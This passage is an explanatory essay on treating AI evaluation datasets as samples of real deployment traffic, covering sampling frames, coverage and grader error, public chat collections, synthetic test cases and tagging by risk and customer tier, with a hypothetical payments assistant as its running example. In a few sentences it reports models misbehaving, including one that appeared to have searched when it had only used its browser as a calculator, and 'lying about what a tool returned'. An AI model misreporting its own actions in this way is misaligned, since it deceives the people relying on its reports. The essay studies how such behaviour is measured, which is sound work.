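# Evaluation datasets as samples of deployment: coverage, tagging by language, risk and customer tier, and the limits of representativeness

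## What an evaluation dataset is a sample of

An evaluation dataset is a collection of test cases for judging how an AI system behaves. For a chatbot, a case is usually a question or the opening part of a conversation. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each reply is acceptable, and the share of unacceptable replies is the system's failure rate on that dataset. Developers use these rates when deciding whether to release a model.

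A team cannot test the millions of conversations that will follow a release, so it tests a thousand and hopes to learn about the later ones from them. Pollsters and census offices have made inferences of this kind for more than a century, and most of the sampling vocabulary comes from them.

A hypothetical payments company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about transfers, refunds, fees and blocked accounts. The assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. The company wants to switch to a new model. Before it does, it wants to know how often that model will make mistakes, but it can grade only 1,000 cases.

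### Population, frame, sample and unit

The *target population* is every use of a stated product, within a stated period, that the evaluators want to draw conclusions about. For the payments company, it might be every conversation that customers hold with the assistant in the month after the switch. The company can't pick cases from that population because those conversations haven't happened yet. It has only a log of last month's conversations, or the part of them that it stored. Statisticians call such a list the *sampling frame*, and only cases on it can be selected. The 1,000 conversations that the company picks from the log are the *sample*.

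A frame rarely matches its population exactly. Deming (1961), in *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management of Statistical Surveys and Experiments*, called the missing part the "gap" and held that judging whether a frame is adequate requires knowledge of the subject rather than of statistical theory. His example was a study of typewriters in businesses that works from a list without the small firms. Someone who knows about small firms has to judge whether they buy typewriters differently, because no formula can show it.

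The evaluators also have to choose a *unit*, the thing they count. It can be a turn (one reply), a whole conversation, a user, or a task, which may stretch over several conversations. The choice can change the reported rate several times over. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week and 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the definition changed along with the unit. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

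The payments assistant's failure rate for the same month depends on whether we count conversations, turns or customers. Suppose its million conversations average five turns each, and 1% of conversations contain one bad reply. That is 10,000 bad replies in 5,000,000 turns, or 0.2%. Suppose also that the conversations come from 250,000 customers. If each bad reply reaches a different customer, 4% of customers get one. If the same 2,500 customers get all of them, the rate is 1%.

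Cleaning the data can unintentionally change the unit being sampled. Martinez (2026), in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, a survey of how companies measure the presence of brands in AI answers, points out that removing duplicates and then weighting the remaining texts equally turns a distribution of events into a distribution of types. If 40,000 customers type the same question about a late refund, deduplication leaves one case, so the dataset still shows the variety of questions but no longer shows how often customers ask them.

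### Sampling error, coverage error and grader error

Suppose the new model fails on 40 of the 1,000 cases, a rate of 4%. Its failure rate in deployment may differ for reasons largely unrelated to one another.

*Sampling error* arises from which cases happen to be drawn. For independent cases its usual size is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, here about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%. Four times as many cases would halve the interval's width. The formula can understate the error when cases share a source and so are not independent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined, among other benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems that come in families with a shared origin. When the problems in a test came from fewer sources, the true spread of scores tripled, but the ordinary interval stayed about as wide. The share of intervals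 that contained the right answer fell from 99% to 54%. A sample of a thousand payments conversations from only fifty customers would have the same problem.

*Coverage error* comes from the gap in the frame, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Suppose 10% of conversations never reach the log because those customers refused storage, and the model fails on 12% of these and 4% of the rest. The true failure rate is 4.8%, but a team that graded every conversation in the log would still report 4.0%. Careful studies have such gaps too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave by running them on about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. Their frame left out business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed their data to be used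 this way. They state that their figures best describe this filtered traffic.

*Grader error* comes from wrong verdicts, and it distorts the reported failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant fails in 1 conversation in 1,000, and the grader catches 95% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. In a month with 1 million conversations, the grader catches 950 of the 1,000 failures and also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good conversations. The reported failure rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten flags are false. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Using human experts does not remove the difficulty, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

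The interval beside a published score normally covers only sampling error, probably because it is the part with a convenient formula. This is an old complaint. In their encyclopedia article *Errors*, Mosteller and Elashoff record the view that statisticians' emphasis on sampling errors had encouraged neglect of other, often more important errors.

### What "representative" means

People who build datasets often call them representative, but the word has no settled meaning. In a series of papers, mostly from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller distinguished nine definitions of a representative sample. According to *Statistics and language*, a chapter of an online textbook, they showed that all nine were common. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) lists several of them: a typical case, a miniature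 of the population, the absence of selective forces, coverage of the population's variety, and "general acclaim" for the data.

The most enduring idea of a representative sample is a miniature of the population. When the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, he promised an "approximate miniature" of the country. But no sample can match its population on every property at once, let alone on every combination of properties. In a 1934 paper, Jerzy Neyman doubted that anyone could define a generally representative *sample*, and instead defined a representative *method* as one that yields good estimates of the population with a known precision. As Chasalow and Levy observe, such a method can produce a sample that is out of proportion to the population, provided that the statistician knows each unit's chance of selection and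 corrects for it.

In machine learning, the meanings of "representative" conflict when groups are small. If 3% of the payments assistant's conversations are in Tagalog, a proportionate sample of 1,000 holds about 30 of them. Someone who understands "representative" as coverage would say that 30 are too few and ask for equal numbers in each language. Whether they favor proportionate or equal numbers, people can call their own dataset representative and the other biased. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone".

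From here on, a *representative sample* means one whose rates, weighted where necessary, estimate the rates in a stated target population. This is close to Neyman's sense. Under this definition, the company can collect extra Tagalog conversations and still have a representative sample, but the word "representative" has no meaning until somebody has named the population.

### Can a dataset stand for general ability?

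Many well-known benchmarks (datasets that researchers share in order to compare systems) have no stated population. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises researchers for treating ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, as a measure of general visual ability, and GLUE, a group of English-language tasks, as a measure of general language understanding. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

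Their argument is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. If a benchmark measured general ability, we would expect its makers to have chosen the tasks systematically or from some theory of that ability. Raji and colleagues found what looked more like "samples of convenience". GLUE's makers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, screened them for problems such as licensing and awkward formats, and kept eight or nine. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images with a known location came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Adding more tasks or images would not make such a dataset a measure of general ability. There is no list of "all tasks that need language understanding", and nobody can say what share of them any one task makes up, so a GLUE score does not estimate a rate across all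 such tasks.

One reply to Raji and colleagues is that a benchmark can compare two models on the same questions without representing anything else, a use they do not deny. They also recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. The payments company has such a task, since its population is a month of conversations with one product. A more ambitious reply is that even a general-purpose chatbot has a population, namely its traffic, and Williams and colleagues did sample ChatGPT's traffic uniformly. Such a sample can support claims about what a model will do for its present users, but not claims about general ability, because traffic records only what people asked a particular product in a particular period. Raji and colleagues' argument seems right against the claims it was aimed at.

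### These questions, or all questions like them

Another possible reply is to treat a benchmark's questions as draws from a larger universe of similar ones. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty around it differs.

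Suppose a benchmark has $m$ questions, the evaluators run the model $n$ times on each, and the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$. As an estimate of benchmark accuracy, the average score varies only because the model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{mn}.$$

As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the score also depends on which questions happened to get into the benchmark, and this adds

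$$\frac{\text{variance of the } p_i \text{ between questions}}{m}.$$

More runs shrink the first quantity and leave the second alone. Only more questions reduce that one.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, it scores exactly 50% on every repetition, so its score on that fixed benchmark has no sampling noise. A fresh set of problems would give a different score. Likewise, if the payments model always fails on the same 40 cases and never on the other 960, its failure rate on those 1,000 cases is 4% with no uncertainty, but its failure rate over the month's conversations still has the interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

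A common shortcut is to pool repeated runs and treat them as $mn$ independent trials, but this gives an interval of the wrong width for both targets. Ye cites a finding on code evaluation in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide for new ones. The choice of target can also change the conclusion, since *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

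The same summary shows how one average can hide the two kinds of variation. A set of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when asked the same question again, but their results varied more from one question to the next. NIST uses regression models to separate the two kinds of variation.

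However, none of this answers Raji and colleagues. The wider interval depends on the assumption that the questions resemble random draws from all similar questions. If the makers picked whatever was convenient, the interval applies only to questions like those and does not account for others.

### Estimating rates and finding failures

Evaluation datasets do two jobs, and Williams and colleagues describe the usual tests as doing both at once: stressing the model in situations that are very unlikely in real traffic, and helping to characterize misbehaviour, including how often it will occur. A representative sample suits estimating rates. To find failures, evaluators build a *challenge set*, which they deliberately fill with hard, adversarial or dangerous cases.

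The failure rate on a challenge set is not a deployment rate, and the two can differ greatly. OpenAI's challenge set contains real prompts on which models had previously misbehaved. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, broke the harassment policy on 21.0% of them. In production, Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, or 0.06%, which is about 330 times lower. For extremism, the production rate was the higher of the two. GPT-5.4 and the preceding model both scored zero failures on the challenge set, but in production GPT-5.4 had 4.6 violations per 100,000 turns, more than five times the preceding model's rate.

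OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, warns that error rates on the challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, reports both scores on the challenging prompts and forecasts from an approximately representative sample of conversations, such as 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. As Martinez points out, a benchmark for controlled comparison, or a panel that gives extra weight to situations someone considers important, misleads only when somebody presents it as an estimate of usage.

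A representative sample has the opposite weakness, as the payments company's traffic shows. "Routine" conversations are about things like when a transfer will arrive, "sensitive" ones are about things like a disputed charge, and "severe" ones are those in which a wrong answer could cost someone their savings.

| Property | Group | Conversations a month | Expected in a random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
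| Risk | Routine | 970,000 | 970 |
| | Sensitive | 29,000 | 29 |
| | Severe | 1,000 | 1 |
| Customer tier | Free | 900,000 | 900 |
| | Business | 90,000 | 90 |
| | Enterprise | 10,000 | 10 |
| Language | English | 850,000 | 850 |
| | Spanish | 120,000 | 120 |
| | Tagalog | 30,000 | 30 |

With about ten enterprise conversations in the sample, one extra failure raises the measured enterprise failure rate by about ten percentage points. Each sampled conversation has a 0.1% chance of being severe, so there is about a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) that the sample contains no severe conversations, even though a thousand take place every month. If severity is unrelated to language, 30 of those thousand are in Tagalog, and the sample has about a 3% chance of including at least one severe Tagalog conversation.

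The company could instead fill its dataset with severe conversations. It would learn much more about how the assistant fails, but the dataset's overall failure rate would not match the rate in any month of actual use. If the company knows how heavily it favoured each group, it can correct the rate by weighting the cases. This doesn't work for cases found by searching for whatever made the model fail, because nobody knows how likely such a case was to be included.

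## Choosing where the cases come from, and who is left out

Weights can restore a group's share of the results only if the sample includes that group, so the choice of source comes before any decision about numbers. The payments company can draw cases from production logs (its stored conversations with customers), its employees' use of the assistant, or a public collection of chats with another assistant. It can also pay experts to write cases or have a language model generate them.

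### Production logs

A sample from production logs can include any conversation that the company stored and is allowed to reuse. These logs come closer to the target population than any other source because they contain customers' own spelling mistakes, half-explained problems and follow-up questions. Drawing another thousand cases costs almost nothing, but removing personal details and deciding which replies were wrong is expensive.

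Logs often record what happened after a reply, but that record can mislead about whether the reply was wrong. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* gives an example. GitHub, a host for software projects, scans code for passwords and access keys that developers have published by accident, and it wanted a language model to weed out false alarms. Its data showed which alarms developers had closed, but a developer might close an alarm because it was false, because they had already replaced the exposed key, or because the alarm was blocking other work. GitHub advises treating such outcomes as signals rather than truth, and checking important or ambiguous ones by hand. Likewise, a payments customer who leaves without complaining may have got a good answer or given up.

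Bias in a log is hard to notice because reviewers can't see the conversations it leaves out. Williams and colleagues used a very large log for their June 2026 study, but they excluded users who had not given permission, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, the API (the programming interface through which other companies' software calls the models), Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), OpenAI's own employees, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history. The missing conversations probably differ from the rest in ways that matter. People may choose a temporary chat for things they don't want on record, and a conversation about an attached contract is unlike one about a recipe. The researchers later compared their forecasts with what happened after release, but they applied the same filters to the later traffic, so a good match can't show that the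 exclusions were harmless.

### How privacy terms remove customer tiers

Some of these gaps result from promises to customers. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, it does not by default use data from its Enterprise, Business, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers products, or from the API, to train or improve its models. Williams and colleagues required permission for "model improvements" before they evaluated anyone's conversations, so they seem to have treated the promise as covering evaluation too. OpenAI also lets Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers control how long it keeps their data, so some conversations may be deleted before anyone draws a sample.

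These promises are reasonable, but they remove whole customer tiers from the sampling frame. Suppose the payments company has made similar promises to its business and enterprise customers. Its usable log then lacks 10% of all conversations, or 100,000 a month. If the new model fails in 4% of free-tier conversations and its failure rate in the other tiers is unknown, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 3.6% (if no conversations in the missing tiers fail) to 13.6% (if all of them do).

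### What a large self-selected log is worth

It's tempting to think that a log of half a million conversations must be good enough, whoever is missing. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how far this is from true. The difference between the average in the recorded data and the average in the whole population is exactly

$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma .$$

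Here $f$ is the share of the population that was recorded, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, such as whether the reply failed. The remaining term, $\rho$, is the correlation across the whole population between being recorded and the outcome. It is zero if failures are equally common in recorded and unrecorded conversations. Random selection keeps $\rho$ tiny, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$ in a population of $N$, but it can be much larger when customers choose whether to be recorded.

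To see what a log is worth, we can ask how large a simple random sample would have the same typical error. A random sample of $n$ cases has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, as long as it is a small part of the population. Setting this equal to the error above and solving for $n$ gives the effective size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

If the payments company logs half of its million conversations, $f/(1-f)$ is 1. With a correlation of 0.05, $1/\rho^2$ is 400, so the 500,000 logged conversations are about as informative as 400 random ones.

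A small difference between logged and unlogged conversations can produce a correlation of 0.05. Suppose that customers with complicated problems are more likely to refuse storage, and that the model fails in 3% of logged conversations and 5% of unlogged ones. The true failure rate is 4%, and the correlation is about 0.05 in size. A team that graded the whole log would report 3.0%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 percentage points either way, and would be very confident of a wrong number. In Meng's words, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." By the same calculation, the log in the earlier example, which lacked only 10% of conversations, gives an estimate about as accurate as one from 700 random conversations.

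The formula for effective size does not include the size of the population, so half of ten million conversations, with the same correlation, would still be worth 400 random ones. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large online survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The problem goes away only when coverage is nearly complete. With a correlation of 0.05, a log of 99% of conversations would be worth about 40,000 random ones. A statistics blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), warns against applying intuitions about 99% samples to data that are large but far less complete.

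Nobody can calculate the correlation from the log, because the log contains only recorded cases. Meng could calculate it for the election because the official results arrived later. The payments company might get a rough idea from data it has on every customer, such as formal complaints, by checking whether customers who refuse storage complain more. The 0.05 above is an assumption, and the formula applies to an unweighted average. If the company knows which groups are under-recorded and weights them properly, the remaining correlation may be smaller.

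When failures are rare, even a small correlation between whether a conversation is logged and whether it fails can hide all of them. If half of conversations are logged and 1 in 1,000 is a failure, the correlation can't exceed about 0.032 in size. At 0.032, every failure could be in the unlogged half, and the log would show none.

### Getting the missing customers back

The payments company can cover an excluded tier by letting those customers run the test themselves. It gives an enterprise customer access to the new model and a set of grading instructions. The customer replays its own conversations and sends back only the number of cases and failures, so no text leaves its systems. This takes staff time on the customer's side, and the payments company can't check the grading. The customers who agree are probably better organised than those who don't, so the sample is again self-selected,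 this time by company.

Meng's result suggests asking a small random sample of customers for permission and working hard to get each one's consent. A few hundred conversations collected this way could be more useful than the entire free-tier log for questions about business customers. But if only 40% agree, the sample is partly self-selected again.

A company can also pay people for their chat histories. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (*Bowling with ChatGPT*, 2026) recruited 300 people who requested their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated them. Each person received $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey, which came to about $2,100 for 138,000 conversations, excluding optional extras. Most public collections record people who know that researchers are watching, but most of these conversations can't have been shaped by the study, because the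 histories went back as far as December 2022 and collection began only in July 2025.

The panel was still far from typical. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Karnam and colleagues found only 837 people who met that standard among the 2.6 million users in WildChat, a public collection. Of the 300 volunteers, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. About 30% had a paid individual subscription, but a panel of individuals doesn't cover the enterprise tier.

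Finally, a company can analyse conversations without letting its staff read them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Software removed personal information, a language model labelled each conversation, and the researchers published only averages over more than 200 users. The payments company could run its grader over business conversations in the same way, if its contracts allow even that.

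This protects customers, but it also hides the cases evaluators most want to read. A 200-user threshold would suppress the severe Tagalog conversations entirely, since there are only about 30 a month. It also makes errors in the labels harder to catch. To check the model's judgements of whether users had completed their tasks, Hicke and Tomlinson needed two people to read some of the conversations. The model agreed with these readers on only 52% and 39% of the checked sample, though Hicke and Tomlinson estimate 72% and 81% for ordinary traffic, where easy cases are more common.

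### Employees' conversations

A company's own staff are often the first people to use a product, and getting their permission to use their logs is comparatively easy. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox used staff queries to evaluate Dash, an assistant that finds a company's files and answers questions about them. Dropbox collected logs from employees trying it out, removed identifying details, ranked the most common queries, and had internal annotators provide some of the labels.

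Such a dataset contains only employees' queries. Employees know the product, share a vocabulary, and may forgive or work around the product's faults. Dropbox wanted the logs partly to capture unusual real-world phrasing, but choosing the top queries presumably removes much of it. Staff at the payments company would ask plenty of questions about fees and transfers, but few would ask in Tagalog why their account was blocked on the day their rent was due.

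Employees are sometimes the population an evaluation is meant to represent. Williams and colleagues left employees out of their ChatGPT sample, but they drew about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI staff for another experiment, because they wanted to know how a model would behave when people inside the company used it. They could use only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, so the sampling frame was still incomplete.

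### Public chat collections

Outside researchers usually can't see company logs, so they rely on collections of conversations that anyone can download. The best known is WildChat, whose makers offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website in exchange for consent to publish the conversations. The largest public version covers April 2023 to July 2025. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models but has little information about its users.

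These collections cost nothing to download, but they contain only people who found the site and didn't mind publishing what they typed. Someone worried about a missing payment would be unlikely to paste the details there. WildChat's public release also excludes conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). That filter removes many of the conversations a safety team would most want to see.

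Other collections gather chats that users chose to share. ShareGPT collected them through a browser extension, and *ShareChat* (2025) used links that people had posted publicly. *ShareChat* says users are likely to share conversations they find appropriate or valuable, which would leave out many dull, private and embarrassing ones. More than 70% of its conversations are with ChatGPT and under 1% with Claude, but the paper can't determine how much of this reflects actual sharing and how much results from its collection method.

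Hicke and Tomlinson measured WildChat's bias by comparing it with Bing Copilot. Even among users active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations, against 5.1% in Copilot. Creative writing made up 21.6% against 3.5%, and travel 0.6% against 3.2%. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users in their mix of subjects and tasks, probably because WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI systems. Some WildChat users were evidently programs that sent huge numbers of identically worded requests for translation and similar jobs.

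The comparison with Copilot shows that WildChat differs sharply from one mainstream product, but we can't infer from it how far WildChat is from all chatbot use. Copilot is attached to a search engine, and the sample came only from its English-language interface in 2024. At the start of the study period, 62% of Copilot's conversations were simple lookups of information.

### Can WildChat replace private logs?

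A biased collection may still give useful answers, and OpenAI was in a position to check. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, had each of three GPT-5-series models write a new final reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic after each model's release. (They had made forecasts from recent private logs in the same way.)

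The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent logs. If the true rate of some misbehaviour is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 4 or 24 per 100,000. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) got a surprisingly good result from conversations two to three years older than the traffic they were predicting. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were only a greeting. The old conversations still brought out a fault peculiar to GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The fault appeared at about the same rate as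 in real use.

The forecasts were weakest for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. In a version of the test with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for six such categories than for the others. The exact ratio probably means little, because it can become very large when one of the rates is close to zero. But a second measure that allows for small counts also showed significantly worse forecasts for these categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and it can't show how a model behaves in situations missing from the dataset.

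Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for deception-like categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the increase could be due to chance. The researchers tested the forecasts only against ChatGPT's traffic. WildChat consists of older ChatGPT conversations, and they say it is unclear whether it would predict other companies' models equally well.

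WildChat seems well worth using for outside researchers who have no other source of real conversations. The payments company would gain much less from it. If the 63.9% carried over, the company would still pick the wrong model more than a third of the time, and there is little reason to expect even 63.9% for questions about blocked accounts.

### Cases written by experts

Experts can write cases about situations that no log contains, such as a new kind of fraud or a product that doesn't exist yet. They can also supply the correct answer, which a log lacks. But their cases are expensive. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of questions about documents, ViDoRe V3, that took 12,000 hours of annotation, or roughly six years of full-time work for one person.

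When experts write the cases, the dataset can include only what they think of. Their questions tend to be tidy and contain all the needed facts, and subjects that nobody thought to cover are missing. If fraud specialists write 200 of the payments company's 1,000 cases, the failure rate on those 200 may differ from the rate on real severe conversations. Knowing that severe conversations make up 0.1% of traffic lets the company weight that group correctly, but it doesn't make the specialists' questions typical of the group.

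### Synthetic cases

A language model can write thousands of test cases in an afternoon. Sharma and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed CoverSynth to generate test cases for companies that have documents but no record of what users ask. A model reads the documents, infers what kinds of people would use them, and drafts questions for each kind. A program checks that every quotation offered as evidence occurs in the source, and other models check that the evidence supports the answer. The system makes unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones, for example by adding a false premise.

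The tests of CoverSynth used five document collections. Existing question sets for these collections, three supplied with them and two machine-generated, missed between 31% and 59% of the groups of related concepts. CoverSynth's questions missed fewer groups in every collection and none in three. But covering the documents doesn't guarantee that the questions represent the users. CoverSynth spreads its questions almost evenly over the kinds of user it has inferred, whereas 90% of the payments company's conversations come from one tier. Questions built from help pages also can't include problems that no help page covers, except those the system deliberately makes unanswerable.

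The bias can also affect difficulty. Sharma and colleagues tested twelve search systems on RepLiQA, a collection of fictional documents. Every system found all the right documents on every attempt for 91% of the human-written questions, but for only 12% of the generated ones. They count the greater difficulty as an advantage, and it is one for choosing between systems, since a question that every system gets right can't separate them. Generated cases are also useful for finding failures, where realistic frequencies matter less. But to estimate a failure rate, we would need to know which set is closer to what real users ask, and we can't learn that from either percentage.

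### How published benchmarks choose their items

A team short of time can use an existing benchmark, but it also inherits the benchmark makers' choices. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They report that 27.0% used convenience sampling, meaning that the makers took whatever was readily available. Elsewhere in the paper, however, 27.0% is the share that combined convenience sampling with other methods, and a further 12.3% used convenience sampling alone, so the true total may be nearer 39%. Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling, where stratified means drawing separately from each group.

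More often, the makers deliberately chose items to cover a range of situations (55.2%) or kept items that met some rule (46.2%). Many used more than one method, so the shares overlap. Neither method on its own gives items a known chance of being selected, though neither is careless.

Bean and colleagues also explain how borrowed questions introduce hidden bias. AIME, a mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic with awkward numbers. A bank's training quiz would have a similar problem as a source for the payments company, because its writers would have removed the confusion that makes real customers' questions hard.

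Safety benchmarks differ from ordinary use on purpose. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using both the words in the texts and numerical representations of their meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19, where 1 would mean identical. The average similarity between the benchmarks and the real queries was about 0.056.

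This confirms that the two benchmarks don't represent ordinary chats, which few people would have claimed. Any collection on a single theme, such as recipes, would probably resemble itself more than it resembles general conversation. Kaur stresses that the result doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. They could differ from ordinary use and still be close to what attackers type, as their designers intended. Checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Even if the wording were similar, failure rates could differ, since a model may refuse a request in one phrasing and comply in another.

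### Before launch, when no logs exist

Suppose the payments company hasn't launched its assistant yet. It has no production logs, but it may have years of emails and calls to its human support staff. These contain real customers' problems. However, people probably write differently to a person than to a chatbot, and customers who prefer to look things up themselves are missing.

Dropbox and GitHub both started from other people's data. At Dropbox, Kulkarni and colleagues first used three public question sets, which tested searching very long documents, handling several relevant documents, and combining facts to reach an answer. They later added the employee logs and questions that a language model wrote about the company's most widely shared files. GitHub advises using synthetic and open datasets to fill gaps when production data are scarce, sensitive or not yet available, but not to replace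 realistic cases. A list of passwords can test whether a model recognises common formats, but not whether it picks out the right string in real code, where a harmless example may sit beside the one in question. GitHub's team therefore adapted outside examples to its own task, corrected labels that didn't fit its definitions, and wrote cases with distracting values and missing context.

All of these choices are provisional until customers use the system. Once Dropbox began scoring live traffic, Kulkarni and colleagues found failures that their synthetic sets had often missed, including rare file formats, prompts cut off for length, and an inconsistent tone when users mixed languages. They added these cases to the next version of the dataset. This is a good way to stop old failures from returning, but cases chosen because the assistant failed on them belong in a challenge set, separate from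 the random sample.

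## Tagging cases by risk and customer tier

A person or program has to read each conversation in the payments assistant's logs and record whether it is routine, sensitive or severe. A property recorded this way is a *tag*, and the cases that share a tag value, or a combination of values, form a *slice*. Tags let the company report a failure rate for severe conversations or for enterprise customers instead of a single average. If the tags are wrong, the rate will be for a different group of conversations.

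### Designing a tag

Each tag should hold the answer to one question. Langfuse's *Designing datasets for AI applications*, a guide from a company that makes software for testing such applications, proposes a category called "difficulty or risk" whose values are routine, ambiguous, hard, adversarial and business-critical. A customer who pastes in a forged bank letter and asks the assistant to release a large payment has written something hard, adversarial and business-critical. Two annotators could choose different values for it without disagreeing about the conversation at all. Separate tags for difficulty, hostile intent and business importance would avoid this. (Langfuse is advising on a first dataset of 15 to 30 cases, where the overlap does little damage.)

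Each value also needs a written definition. "A wrong answer could cost someone their savings" leaves open whether $500 counts if that is all the customer has, so the definition should settle such cases with examples from both sides of the line. A longer definition isn't always better. When Anthropic (2026) automatically labeled its users' conversations for *Economic primitives*, it found that a simple classifier sometimes matched human ratings better than a nuanced one.

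Some cases fit none of a tag's values, and annotators need a way to record that. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, collected 20,000 sessions of coding-agent traffic and had a Claude model tag them by task type, usage scenario, technical domain and the user's role. For task type, 10,354 sessions (51.77%) got no label. The researchers allowed sessions to go unlabelled because real requests can combine several goals or involve specialised work that fits no single category. About 5,400 of the sessions had nothing to do with code, but even if all of those were unlabelled, about a third of the coding sessions must have been unlabelled too.

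Shi and colleagues then calculated the share of each task type among only the 9,646 labelled sessions. They say this clearly, but a hurried reader could easily mistake these shares for shares of all traffic. A task type that made up 40% of the labelled sessions could make up anywhere from 19% to 71% of all sessions, depending on what the unlabelled ones were.

"Unassigned" can mean that nobody has looked at the case yet, that the text gives too little information, that several values apply, or that none does. Recording the reason helps, because more annotation fixes some of these problems and a better list of values fixes others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has used an "unclear/unknown" value for severity. Its *CSETv0* page lists 16 incidents under that value, compared with 12 under moderate and 6 under severe.

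The record should also show who or what assigned each tag, including the version if it was a model. Anthropic changed its classifying model between two reports and notes that different models can give different labels, though the effect is usually modest. Without the version, the payments company couldn't tell a real rise in severe conversations from the effect of a new classifier. A short reason for each tag also helps. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sorts the AI Incident Database's reports with a Claude model and stores a brief justification for every decision, so that a reader can see how a mistake came about.

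Finally, two annotators should tag some of the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when nearly everything is routine. Two people who assigned the three risk levels at random, in the proportions 97%, 2.9% and 0.1%, would agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

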